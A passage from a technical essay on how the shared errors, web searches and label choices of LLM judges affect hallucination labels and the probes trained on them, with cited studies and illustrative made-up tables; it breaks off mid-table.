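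All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On the two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The true label in these tests was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is less of a problem with names and dates.

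Adding different kinds of models raises n_eff but does not always improve the labels. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, n_eff rose from 1.88 to 3.83 on RewardBench, and the majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%, although its n_eff was only 1.41. On a second dataset, where the judges chose the safer of two answers, the eleven-model panel did best. Because n_eff measures how much independent information the votes contain, it can be higher for a panel of several poor but independent judges even when one accurate judge would give better labels.

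Better ways of combining judges' votes might help, but the evidence is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, two of which usually agree. On one item the votes are 0, 1 and 1, so the majority label is 1. Treating the judges as independent gives label 1 a probability of 0.968. But these votes are about 25 times as likely when the true label is 0 as when it is 1, so if both labels are equally common, the correct probability of label 1 is 0.038.

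In their real data, accounting for the couplings raised accuracy from 80.4% for a simple majority to 91.2% on the relevance task, and from 56.1% to about 80% on summaries. The established methods Kohli tested, which give more weight to accurate judges but assume independence, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall caused by correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues accounted for correlations when choosing which majority labels to keep, but neither of their two methods beat a simple majority on eight sets of factual claims.

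A panel of LLM judges labelling hallucinations is most useful for correcting mistakes that only one judge makes. A majority vote doesn't correct a false belief that most of the judges share, so shared errors can make up a larger part of the errors that remain. Human labels could show whether a stricter rule, such as rejecting a claim when even one judge objects, catches enough extra hallucinations to justify the extra false flags.

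### How much agreement the tests create

Most of these studies used closed-book multiple-choice questions, and some of the agreement may come from the tests themselves. Random picking is an unrealistic baseline because test writers choose wrong options that tempt people. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two unrelated models would then agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time when both are wrong, not far below the 60% agreement on HELM. With ten options, one wrong option would have to attract about 64% of the wrong answers to produce the 42% agreement on Hugging Face.

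Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth and that accurate models may prefer these. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

A judge of long answers accepts or rejects a claim that the studied model has already produced as plausible. This task is neither a multiple-choice question nor an open one, but a false claim is like a tempting wrong option, so the multiple-choice results are more relevant than they first appear.

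Faulty answer keys also create false agreement. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they are unlikely to explain the averages. Even if all models agreed on every question with a faulty key, such questions would have to make up 40% of joint errors on HELM, and about a third on Hugging Face, for agreement on the remaining errors to fall to chance.

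Missing information can have a similar effect. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test were about a document the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling issued after their training.

Models may also prefer certain letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined whether 24 models tend to get the same groups of questions right or wrong, as they should if those questions require the same missing knowledge. Apart from general ability, the strongest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters. This preference followed the letters when the options were reordered, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Just a marginal pattern remained when models got credit only for questions they answered correctly in every order. The analysis covers which questions models fail, not which wrong options they choose,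 so it does not refute the leaderboard results.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) accounted for such preferences in an exploratory check on graduate-level science questions. GPT models still chose the same wrong options as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than expected, but the check did not find this for Claude Opus 4.7.

Models also make many more errors in free text than on these tests. No model in the Colombian study scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness in free-text answers, although the best model answered 90.5% of the closed questions correctly. Agreement between models on the few test questions that a strong model gets wrong may therefore not be typical of their agreement on the many details it gets wrong in an essay.

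### Shared inventions in free text

Models writing code sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist, and these invented names allow a more direct comparison. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares the names invented by several current models using the Jaccard index, which is the number of names on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. The average over all pairs was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest value, 0.342, with 344 of 1,005 names in common. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest, 0.176, despite coming from the same company.

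If two lists are equally long, an index of 0.219 means that about 36% of the names on one list are also on the other. This is a rough estimate of P(B = 1 | Y = 1), the share of the studied model's hallucinations that the judge would also assert. If Δ is 0.58, as in the made-up example in the previous section, beliefs shared at this rate would add about 0.21 to the judge's false-pass rate. The true share could be lower, because two models may invent the same name in answer to different requests, or higher, because a name counts only once even if both models invent it often.

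Models share some types of false claim more often than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, found that 55% of invented modules (units of code that a program can import) came from more than one model, compared with 25% for other kinds of invention. The study suggests that gaps in the training data lead models to similar module names, while other errors depend more on the context. A judge's false-pass rate on one kind of claim may therefore poorly predict its rate on another.

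*HalluScore* (2026) reports how often two models hallucinate on the same general factual questions. The overlap was 62% for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, 66% for two DeepSeek models and 67% for two versions of Grok 4. It was often below 35% between GPT-5 and most other models. These figures are an upper limit on shared false beliefs, since two models can give different false answers to the same question. A judge that would have given a different wrong answer may still reject the answer it reads, and web search may help it find the correct one.

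## Does web search free the judge from the model's blind spots?

The studied models usually answer from memory, so a judge with web search can read evidence they did not have. This should help when neither model learned a fact, such as a solar cell's efficiency, because the judge can look it up. Search can also correct something false that the judge learned, but only if the judge looks for evidence, finds a page that contradicts what it learned and relies on the page over its own memory.

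### How much search improves fact-checking

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on statements that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. On 6,137 statements, search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. Two Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than the standard versions did without it.

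Web search may help a judge of hallucinations less than it helped models check the PolitiFact statements. PolitiFact's article about each statement was online, and the two GPT models linked to that article in 44–46% of their answers. Nobody has written a fact-check of most details in a biography generated by Llama, and a search on an obscure subject may find nothing useful.

Models with search often failed to find or use PolitiFact's verdicts, even though these were on the web. When the researchers also supplied six summaries of PolitiFact articles, which nearly always included the right one, macro F1 rose by a further 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for GPT-4o mini. The summaries contained the verdicts, so the models could copy them.

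Search can also make an answer worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives examples from several models, including a GPT-OSS-120B answer whose factuality score was 1 without search and lower with it.

### From the judge's memory to its label

Obeso and colleagues let Claude rely on its own knowledge as well as on sources, so it could accept a claim from memory alone. Even when Claude searched, its memory could affect the label at several points.

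A judge has to choose which parts of an answer to check. Obeso and colleagues prompted Claude to look for things the model had "clearly bullshitted", not small technicalities. A false claim that matches the judge's memory is unlikely to look obviously invented.

Obeso and colleagues tested the pipeline on rewritten Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors. Claude missed 175 of them, in every case because it had not picked out the false passage as something to label. It rejected all 729 that it did pick out. The test doesn't show whether Claude overlooked the 175 because it believed them, since a language model had planted the errors on purpose.

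An overlooked error still affects the probe, because the training objective treats all text outside the labelled spans as true, although with less weight.

The judge may also decide not to search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions on common knowledge and 200 on news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web for 90–92% of the news questions but for 2 of the 200 common-knowledge questions.

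This is efficient when a model's memory is right, as it almost always was on the common-knowledge questions. But a model that is confident of something false may also skip the search. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It answered another 62 from memory, and its overall accuracy implies that about 20 of those answers were wrong.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did worse on news questions that contained no recent year or word such as "latest". Their net score, which rewards a correct answer after a search and penalises most failures to search, fell from 0.83–0.85 to 0.57–0.58. A claim that a chemist joined an academy in 1946 contains no such cue. However, Claude probably searched more often in the labelling pipeline, because Obeso and colleagues asked it to search for every entity, whereas most of the models in the multiple-choice test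 had instructions to search only for current information or obscure facts.

Once the judge decides to search, it has to write a query. If it searches for the chemist's name with "academy 1946", the search engine will favour pages that contain those words, including any that repeat the error. A search for her name and "memberships" is more neutral.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem in invented worlds, keeping the question and the available documents fixed. Some agents (models that can use tools over several steps) start with no hypothesis and others with a wrong one. The study compares their queries, the documents they open and their final answers. In one illustration, an agent of each kind opens a document that contradicts the wrong hypothesis, but their answers still differ. A hallucination judge always starts with a hypothesis, the claim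 it has to check. If its training also taught it that the claim is true, both the hypothesis and the training may bias its search toward confirmation.

The judge then has to choose among the results. It may rate a page as more reliable if the page agrees with its memory. The order of the results may also matter, and the same study tests this by swapping a right and a wrong result on the first page. Researchers often cannot tell which results the judge relied on. In the PolitiFact experiment, 36–37% of the answers by the two GPT models with search contained no link, though the models may still have searched.

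### When a page contradicts the judge's memory

A judge may still mislabel an answer after reading the right page. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o often graded by what it had learned in training, even when it was given a reference answer that contradicted this, while GPT-5 rarely did.

How often a model keeps its remembered answer depends heavily on the evidence it reads. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the name that answered a question with another name in a single passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written counter-evidence, and models followed it 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) gave models 50 to 100 passages, and the share of remembered answers fell below 3.6%. A judge that reads several clear pages should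 therefore be less likely to keep a false belief than one that reads a single awkward snippet.

The type of task also matters. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model did worse when the required answer contradicted what it remembered, except on tasks that needed no knowledge. A model checking a fact can easily use its memory, even if the prompt asks for evidence.

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to search for themselves. They asked each model a question without tools, then asked whether it stood by its answer. They kept the questions on which a model stood by a wrong answer and let it try those again with web search and other tools. The table shows results for four models on BrowseComp, a difficult test of web browsing. The last column gives accuracy on other questions, about which the model usually had no firm belief.

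| Model | Questions it had confidently got wrong | Correct with search | Correct with search on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 116 | 55.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43 | 14.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45 | 6.7% | 1.1% |

With search, Claude answered 64 of its 116 questions correctly, so it corrected more than half of its confident false beliefs. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the other 52 answers repeated the false belief. The experiment did not include a second attempt without tools, so some of the improvement could come from answering a second time rather than from search.

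The two Qwen models rarely found the right answer whether or not they had a false belief, so their low scores mainly reflect poor searching. A judge whose search finds nothing still labels a false claim correctly if it reports that it found nothing, but it wrongly passes the claim if it trusts its memory instead.

A false belief did not seem to lower accuracy on BrowseComp, although the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. On MoNaCo, whose questions require many documents, GPT-5 scored 30.1% on questions it had confidently got wrong and 50.2% on the others. This is only weak evidence that false beliefs interfere with search, because GPT-5 had already answered about 70% of those other questions correctly from memory.

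Judging a claim also differs from answering these questions. The judge can search for one specific claim, which is usually easier than finding an unknown answer. But if the judge shares the model's false belief, having just read the claim in fluent text may strengthen that belief.

Some agents came across the correct answer but did not use it. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the correct answer were most common in the first tenth of the run. Claude often recognised conflicts while working on BrowseComp, but none of its wrong final answers there mentioned a specific unresolved conflict. A researcher who saves only a judge's labels would lose this information.

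Obeso and colleagues' prompt also sets no minimum number of sources, so the judge may stop at the first page that agrees with its memory and keep searching when a page does not. Requiring more searches might not help. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), where all models used the same search engine, Gemini 3 Pro performed best although it searched less than other top models.

Sun and colleagues also tried instructing models to consider other conclusions and report unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that acknowledged a conflict or a specific alternative rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, but the model's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. In a labelling pipeline that counts "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, this instruction would probably reduce false passes and increase false flags.

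### What a good reference answer can do

A verified reference answer removes most of these decisions, because the judge no longer has to find the evidence. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions with corrected answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% that received no clear verdict.

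Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows their agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) when they graded one answer at a time, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Got wrong, no reference | Got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
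| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges' verdicts on questions they had got wrong were little better than chance. The same judges did much better on those questions with a human-written reference, so missing knowledge was the main problem, though the questions may also have been harder to grade.

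A small judge with human references also did better than a large one without them. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on the rest, compared with 0.46 and 0.16 for GPT-4o without references. Letting GPT-4o write its own reference did not help on the questions it had got wrong, where its kappa was 0.13. A judge that recalls an answer and treats it as evidence is much like one that writes its own reference.

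These kappas do not separate false passes from false flags, but the researchers also found that judges accepted more wrong answers on average when the answers were their own. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or had written their own.

Search results vary much more in quality than the references in this experiment. Krumdick and colleagues also tested bad references, and each type resembles something a search might return. The values below cover all five judges on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

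| What the judge received | Kappa | Similar search result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 0.69 | An accurate page that answers the question |
| Reference by GPT-4o that people had verified | 0.61 | Accurate text by a language model |
| Reference for another question | 0.50 | An irrelevant page |
| No reference | 0.46 | No result |
| Reference that people had edited to be wrong | 0.21 | A page with a false statement |

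The reference's accuracy mattered more than who wrote it, and a wrong reference was worse than none. The comparison with web search is imperfect because a judge that searches can compare several pages, while these judges received a single reference as the correct answer. Even so, they sometimes noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, so a judge's memory can also protect it from bad evidence.

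The wrong references mostly caused false flags, since correct answers contradicted them. They would cause a false pass only if an answer contained the same error. A shared error would have been a coincidence in the experiment, but it is much more likely when the studied model learned its error from the page that the judge finds.

### When the web repeats the mistake

Following the evidence is harmful when the evidence is false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 should have answered from its own knowledge, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the text it received contained a plausible contradiction. A judge that readily corrects its own errors to match a web page may just as readily adopt the page's errors.

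Language models can add to this problem by writing false statements that later serve as evidence. Krumdick and colleagues found a clear case in MT-Bench, a public chatbot test whose makers used GPT-4 to write reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions. Of those 40 answers, 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Any judge that used them received some of GPT-4's mistakes as correct answers.

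Something similar could happen with invented citations, which matter here because Obeso and colleagues included about 1,000 prompts that ask for references. If a model invents a paper and a student copies the citation into an online essay, a judge that searches for the title finds the essay and may accept the paper as real. An invented software package is even harder to catch if someone later publishes a real package under that name, because the judge will find it.

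A judge could avoid some of these errors by looking for the cited paper itself instead of a mention of it. It could also ignore pages published after language models came into wide use, but this would exclude good recent sources and would not remove older human errors. Several pages that agree are weak evidence if they all copied the same source.

People who check the judge's labels can make the same mistakes as the judge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people long answers by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. A person who finds the same false page as the judge may confirm the judge's wrong label, and the audit will then count that label as correct.

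### A direct test with and without search

A direct test would run one judge on the same set of claims with and without search, then compare the results on the claims it gets wrong without search. The overall false-pass rate would not be enough. In the earlier hypothetical example, the judge accepts 60 of 300 hallucinated claims as true, and search halves the false-pass rate in both cases.

| | Passes among the 60 it believes | Passes among the other 240 | Passes among all 300 | Δ |
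|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without search** | 40 (67%) | 20 (8%) | 60 (20%) | 0.58 |
| **Search mainly corrects false beliefs** | 10 (17%) | 20 (8%) | 30 (10%) | 0.08 |
| **Search mainly corrects other mistakes** | 30 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 30 (10%) | 0.50 |

In the last row, the judge makes half as many false passes as before, but it shares every remaining error with the studied model. The test should also include true claims that the judge rejects without search, to show whether search removes false flags. A second run without search would show how many verdicts change by chance.

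Several studies have run parts of this test, but it is unclear whether anyone has run it in full. DeVerna and colleagues compared fact-checking with and without search on the same statements, but their main results do not separate out the statements a model got wrong without search. They have published their data, so other researchers may be able to do this. However, the statements came mostly from politicians and social media, not from a studied model. Sun and colleagues did select for closed-book errors, but their agents answered questions rather than judging claims.

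Krumdick and colleagues came close to testing this, but they gave judges references rather than web search on questions the judges had got wrong. They released their questions and the human verdicts, so another team could repeat the grading with web search instead. That team would have to block any page containing the published answers, or the judge could look them up.

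## Do judge and model fail together on obscure subjects?

Web search helps a judge only if someone has published the relevant fact. Obscure subjects are hard for both models because the studied model saw little text about them in training and the judge finds few pages on them. But the two models may fail on different claims. For example, the judge may wrongly reject a true detail from the studied model because it finds no confirmation. They fail together when the studied model makes up a detail and the judge accepts it.

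### Accuracy and popularity

By 2023, researchers had found that models answer questions about popular subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones. That year, Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia review later research and conclude that larger models do better on average but still fail on rarely mentioned facts.

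*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in long answers about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. It divided each class into three tiers with equal total page views, so the head contains a few famous subjects and the tail many obscure ones. Llama-3.1-8B split the answers into claims and checked them, first against the subject's Wikipedia page and then with Wikipedia search results added. The table shows the share of claims about rivers that it accepted with the page alone and with the search results added.

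| Tier | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 58% → 55% | 61% → 57% | 74% → 66% |
| Middle | 42% → 43% | 45% → 45% | 63% → 60% |
| Tail | 25% → 29% | 27% → 31% | 50% → 53% |

The checker may have caused some of the drop from head to tail, since it can confirm fewer true claims from a short page. But Llama and GPT-5 also did worse on tail rivers in a comparison that needed no judge. Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata, a public database. Llama's average error rose from about 7% of the listed length for head rivers to 63% for tail rivers, and GPT-5's rose from 10% to 17%.

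Models are not always less accurate on obscure subjects. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject. From the least to the most popular subjects, the share of facts confirmed by reference pages rose from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2 but fell from 69% to 62% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have been more selective about which facts it listed for obscure subjects. In another experiment, it made up facts about 22 of 100 non-existent subjects, compared with 43 for DeepSeek. Obeso and colleagues' prompts discourage such restraint by asking for as many specific details as possible.

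Judges also have less evidence about obscure subjects. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but only 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page, and more than half of those pages are stubs (very short, incomplete articles). Obscure subjects share names more often, too. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a judge that reads about the wrong one may accept a false claim or flag a true one.

The search results in the table changed the verdicts but not the answers. GPT-5's score on head rivers fell by 8 percentage points, so at least 8% of those verdicts changed. The checker read only five paragraphs per claim, so paragraphs from the extra pages may have displaced useful ones. On tail rivers, the extra pages probably confirmed some true claims that the main page did not mention.

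### False passes and false flags

A judge may pass a false detail about a well-known subject because the detail fits what the judge has learned about it. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. A judge trained on similar text has probably learned the same association. A search would quickly correct this error, but it may not correct an error about a less-discussed detail of an equally famous person's life.

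In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Llama-3-8B's answers to 12,293 questions. They stopped the model from using the subject's name when it predicted the answer and measured how much its prediction changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name at least as strongly as correct answers did on average, and an unassociated one otherwise.

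| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model made fewer mistakes about popular subjects, but 29% of those mistakes came from associations, compared with about 1% in the lowest popularity band. Fame alone doesn't explain association errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between scientists and found fewer hallucinations when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%. It attributes the errors to learned links between scientists and institutions, awards or fields.

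It is less clear whether errors about popular subjects are also more stable. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B's answers were confident and consistent for 87% of 45 popular subjects and 13% of 115 rare ones. But these shares appear to include correct answers as well as errors, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear difference between popular subjects and moderately popular ones. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), popularity did not explain which PopQA hallucinations were hard to detect (AUC 0.41).

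A closed-book judge may also pass false claims about obscure subjects because it doesn't know the facts. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), a model caught a larger share of false sentences in areas where it had answered more questions correctly. When Chauhan tested judges on answers to 500 unanswerable questions, the best had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.58. A judge with web search can avoid many of these false passes by rejecting any claim it can't confirm, but it will then reject more true claims.

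### Unverifiable claims counted as false

Obeso and colleagues told Claude to be "skeptical and cautious about highly specific or obscure claims" and to answer "Insufficient Information" instead of guessing. These instructions are reasonable, but they count that answer as hallucinated, so a true detail is more likely to get the label y = 1 if little has been written about it.

Giordano and Razniewski counted unverifiable claims separately from contradicted ones. Across 20 models, their judge found that reference passages contradicted 7.0% of the listed facts and neither confirmed nor contradicted 43.8%. Merging the two groups would label 50.8% of the facts as hallucinated, although the judge found no clear evidence against 86% of them. For Gemma-3-12B, the model Prasad and colleagues studied, the passages contradicted 7.4% of the facts and neither confirmed nor contradicted 76.2%.

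Many of the undecided facts may be made up, but some are true. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata, but the judge could not confirm this because the passages mentioned only Kolkata. The judge read only ten short passages per fact, whereas Claude could search for each claim, so Claude probably left a smaller share undecided.

Obeso and colleagues measured a false-flag rate of 15.8% on rewritten Wikipedia passages, which they acknowledge are probably easier to verify than a model's own writing. At least one web page confirms each unchanged detail in these passages, so the rate could be much higher for true details with little coverage online.

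### Subjects the prompts leave out

The LongFact++ prompts also limit what the probe studies can show about obscure subjects. Refusals provide few claims to label, so the 500 legal prompts cover only famous cases from Wikipedia's list of landmark US court decisions. Another 500 prompts ask for biographies of notable people, and Obeso and colleagues removed explicit refusals. The data therefore contain few subjects that a model would decline to answer questions about, and the measured error rates may not apply to a model that does answer such questions.

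However, an answer about a famous subject can contain obscure details. One labelled legal answer, for example, mentions a BlackBerry Curve 8330. Most LongFact++ prompts also cover narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. A researcher studying popularity should therefore measure it for each claim where possible, rather than for the prompt's subject.

### Familiarity in place of truth

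If a judge flags many true claims about obscure subjects, a probe can match its labels by detecting whether the studied model knows the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that models' activations contain information about whether they know a subject. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

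The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a small number of active features from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. For every feature, they calculated

separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active.

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. To get features that worked for all four entity types, they chose those with the highest minimum score across the types. The best ones were in the middle layers.

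These features affected the models' behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer about a player who did not exist.

A linear probe could directly use such a direction. Suppose the studied model correctly states where a minor chemist was born, but Claude finds no page that confirms it, so the label is y = 1. The unknown-entity feature may be active because the model knows little else about her. Training then rewards the probe for giving a high score to a true claim about an unfamiliar person.

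This could happen even with perfect labels, because models make more mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. Cheang and colleagues labelled answers by comparing them with known correct ones, but detection methods still separated associated hallucinations from correct answers poorly. On Llama-3-8B, the AUCs were 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations. They conclude that the model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned. A probe of this kind would miss many false claims about well-known subjects, and a judge may pass the same claims because it has learned the same association.

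Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in the activations that seems to represent uncertainty. Before Gemma 2B began to answer, this feature predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. A probe could use both this feature and familiarity, and a high overall AUC would not show how much each contributed.

### A test by popularity band

A researcher could measure these effects by sorting claims into popularity bands, having people establish which claims are true, and keeping the judge's three original labels. The people would need books or archives as well as web search, or they would fail to confirm the same claims that the judge fails to confirm. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 claims in each of two bands.

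| Claims | Supported | Not Supported | Insufficient Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-known, true** | 760 | 16 | 24 | 800 |
| **Well-known, hallucinated** | 50 | 130 | 20 | 200 |
| **Obscure, true** | 300 | 25 | 175 | 500 |
| **Obscure, hallucinated** | 40 | 160 | 300 | 500 |

The researcher would calculate the false-flag rate α and the false-pass rate β twice, once with unverifiable claims counted as hallucinated and once without them.

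| Band | α, counted as hallucinated | β, counted as hallucinated | α, dropped | β, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-known** | 5% | 25% | 2% | 28% |
| **Obscure** | 40% | 8% | 8% | 20% |

In this example, the studied model makes more mistakes about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, but the judge accepts fewer of those mistakes as correct (40, compared with 50). Most of the judge's errors on obscure subjects are correct claims that it flags as hallucinations. A closed-book judge that accepts plausible claims when uncertain could show the opposite pattern.

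Dropping the unverifiable claims removes most of the false flags, but it also removes 300 obscure hallucinations that the judge had correctly rejected. Many of these could be complete inventions, such as nonexistent papers, which a search would not find. In total, dropping the unverifiable claims removes 475 of the 1,000 obscure claims and 44 well-known ones, and it raises β on obscure subjects from 8% to 20%. The researcher should therefore report how many claims each band loses.

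The same numbers show how merging the labels can reward a detector that knows nothing about truth. Suppose a detector simply flags every obscure claim. For a detector with only two possible scores,

AUC = (1 + share of hallucinated claims flagged − share of true claims flagged) / 2.

The detector's AUC is 0.66 against the true labels, 0.74 against the judge's merged labels, and 0.63 against the judge's labels with unverifiable claims dropped. Within either band, the AUC is 0.5 because the detector gives every claim in the band the same score. Calculating a real probe's AUC within each band would show how well it works when differences in popularity cannot help much.

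Another check would use only claims that people have confirmed as true. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) compares ten popularity bands and argues that a signal of familiarity should rise steadily with popularity. If a probe's hallucination score falls steadily as true claims become better known, the probe probably relies partly on familiarity.

The choice of popularity measure could affect the results. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between English and Chinese page views for natural disasters. For biographies, Min and colleagues (2023) provided frequency labels from "Very Rare" to "Very Frequent". *Anchored Decoding* (2026) used these labels to show that Llama 3.1 70B is less accurate about people labeled as rare. Obeso and colleagues took their biography prompts from the same source, so the labels may be a quick way to sort some of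 their data.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test. Obeso and colleagues do not report error rates by popularity. Braslavski and colleagues compared verdicts across popularity tiers and sources of evidence, but did not have people check the individual claims about rivers, disasters and cars.

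## What does a probe learn from a judge's mistakes?

A probe trained on a judge's labels learns to predict which claims the judge will flag. Whether it also predicts which claims are false depends on the judge's mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to the studied model's activations, the probe can still rank claims correctly. If the judge makes more mistakes on claims that the probe can recognise from their activations, the probe can learn to reproduce those mistakes as well as detect false claims.

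### The target of training

Let η(h) = P(Y = 1 | h) be the probability that a claim is hallucinated, given the activations h. The claim is true with probability 1 − η(h), and the judge then flags it with probability α(h). It is hallucinated with probability η(h), and the judge then flags it with probability 1 − β(h). Together, these give

P(J = 1 | h) = α(h)(1 − η(h)) + (1 − β(h))η(h) = α(h) + (1 − α(h) − β(h))η(h).

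Training moves the probe's scores toward this probability. Suppose the judge flags 30% of the claims that share a given set of activations. If the probe gives those claims the score p, the average penalty is −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.3, no matter what share of the claims is actually false. A linear probe can only approximate the probability, because its score depends on a single weighted sum of the activations.

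Both error rates are averages over all claims with the same activations. Suppose a judge accepts a false claim about a painter because the only page that refutes it is behind a paywall. The studied model's activations contain no information about the paywall, so the probe cannot learn to recognise such cases, and these errors affect the probe as random errors would. Shared errors are a greater risk because they depend on what the studied model has learned, which its activations probably reflect.

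### Constant error rates

In Obeso and colleagues' test with planted errors, the false-flag rate was 0.158 and the false-pass rate was 175/904, or 0.194. If these rates applied equally to all claims, the target would be 0.158 + 0.648η.

| True probability of hallucination (η) | Target of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.482 |
| 0.9 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 0.806 |

The scores are wrong as probabilities, but a claim with a higher η still gets a higher score whenever α + β is less than 1. The probe's AUC against the true labels depends only on the ranking, so with unlimited data these errors would not lower it. A researcher who knew the two rates could recover the true probability by subtracting 0.158 from the target and dividing by 0.648.

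The errors do matter when data is limited, because they shrink the differences between claims to 64.8% of their true size. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the researcher needs roughly 1/0.648², or 2.4, times as many labels for the same precision.

### When the ranking reverses

Now suppose the judge's error rates depend on the type of claim. One group contains 1,000 popular beliefs, half of them misconceptions that the judge often shares. The other contains 1,000 claims about obscure subjects, most of them true but hard to confirm. Each group has its own recognisable activations. All the numbers except the false-flag rate of 0.158 are made up.

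| | Popular beliefs | Obscure claims |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hallucination (η) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| False-flag rate (α) | 0.158 | 0.4 |
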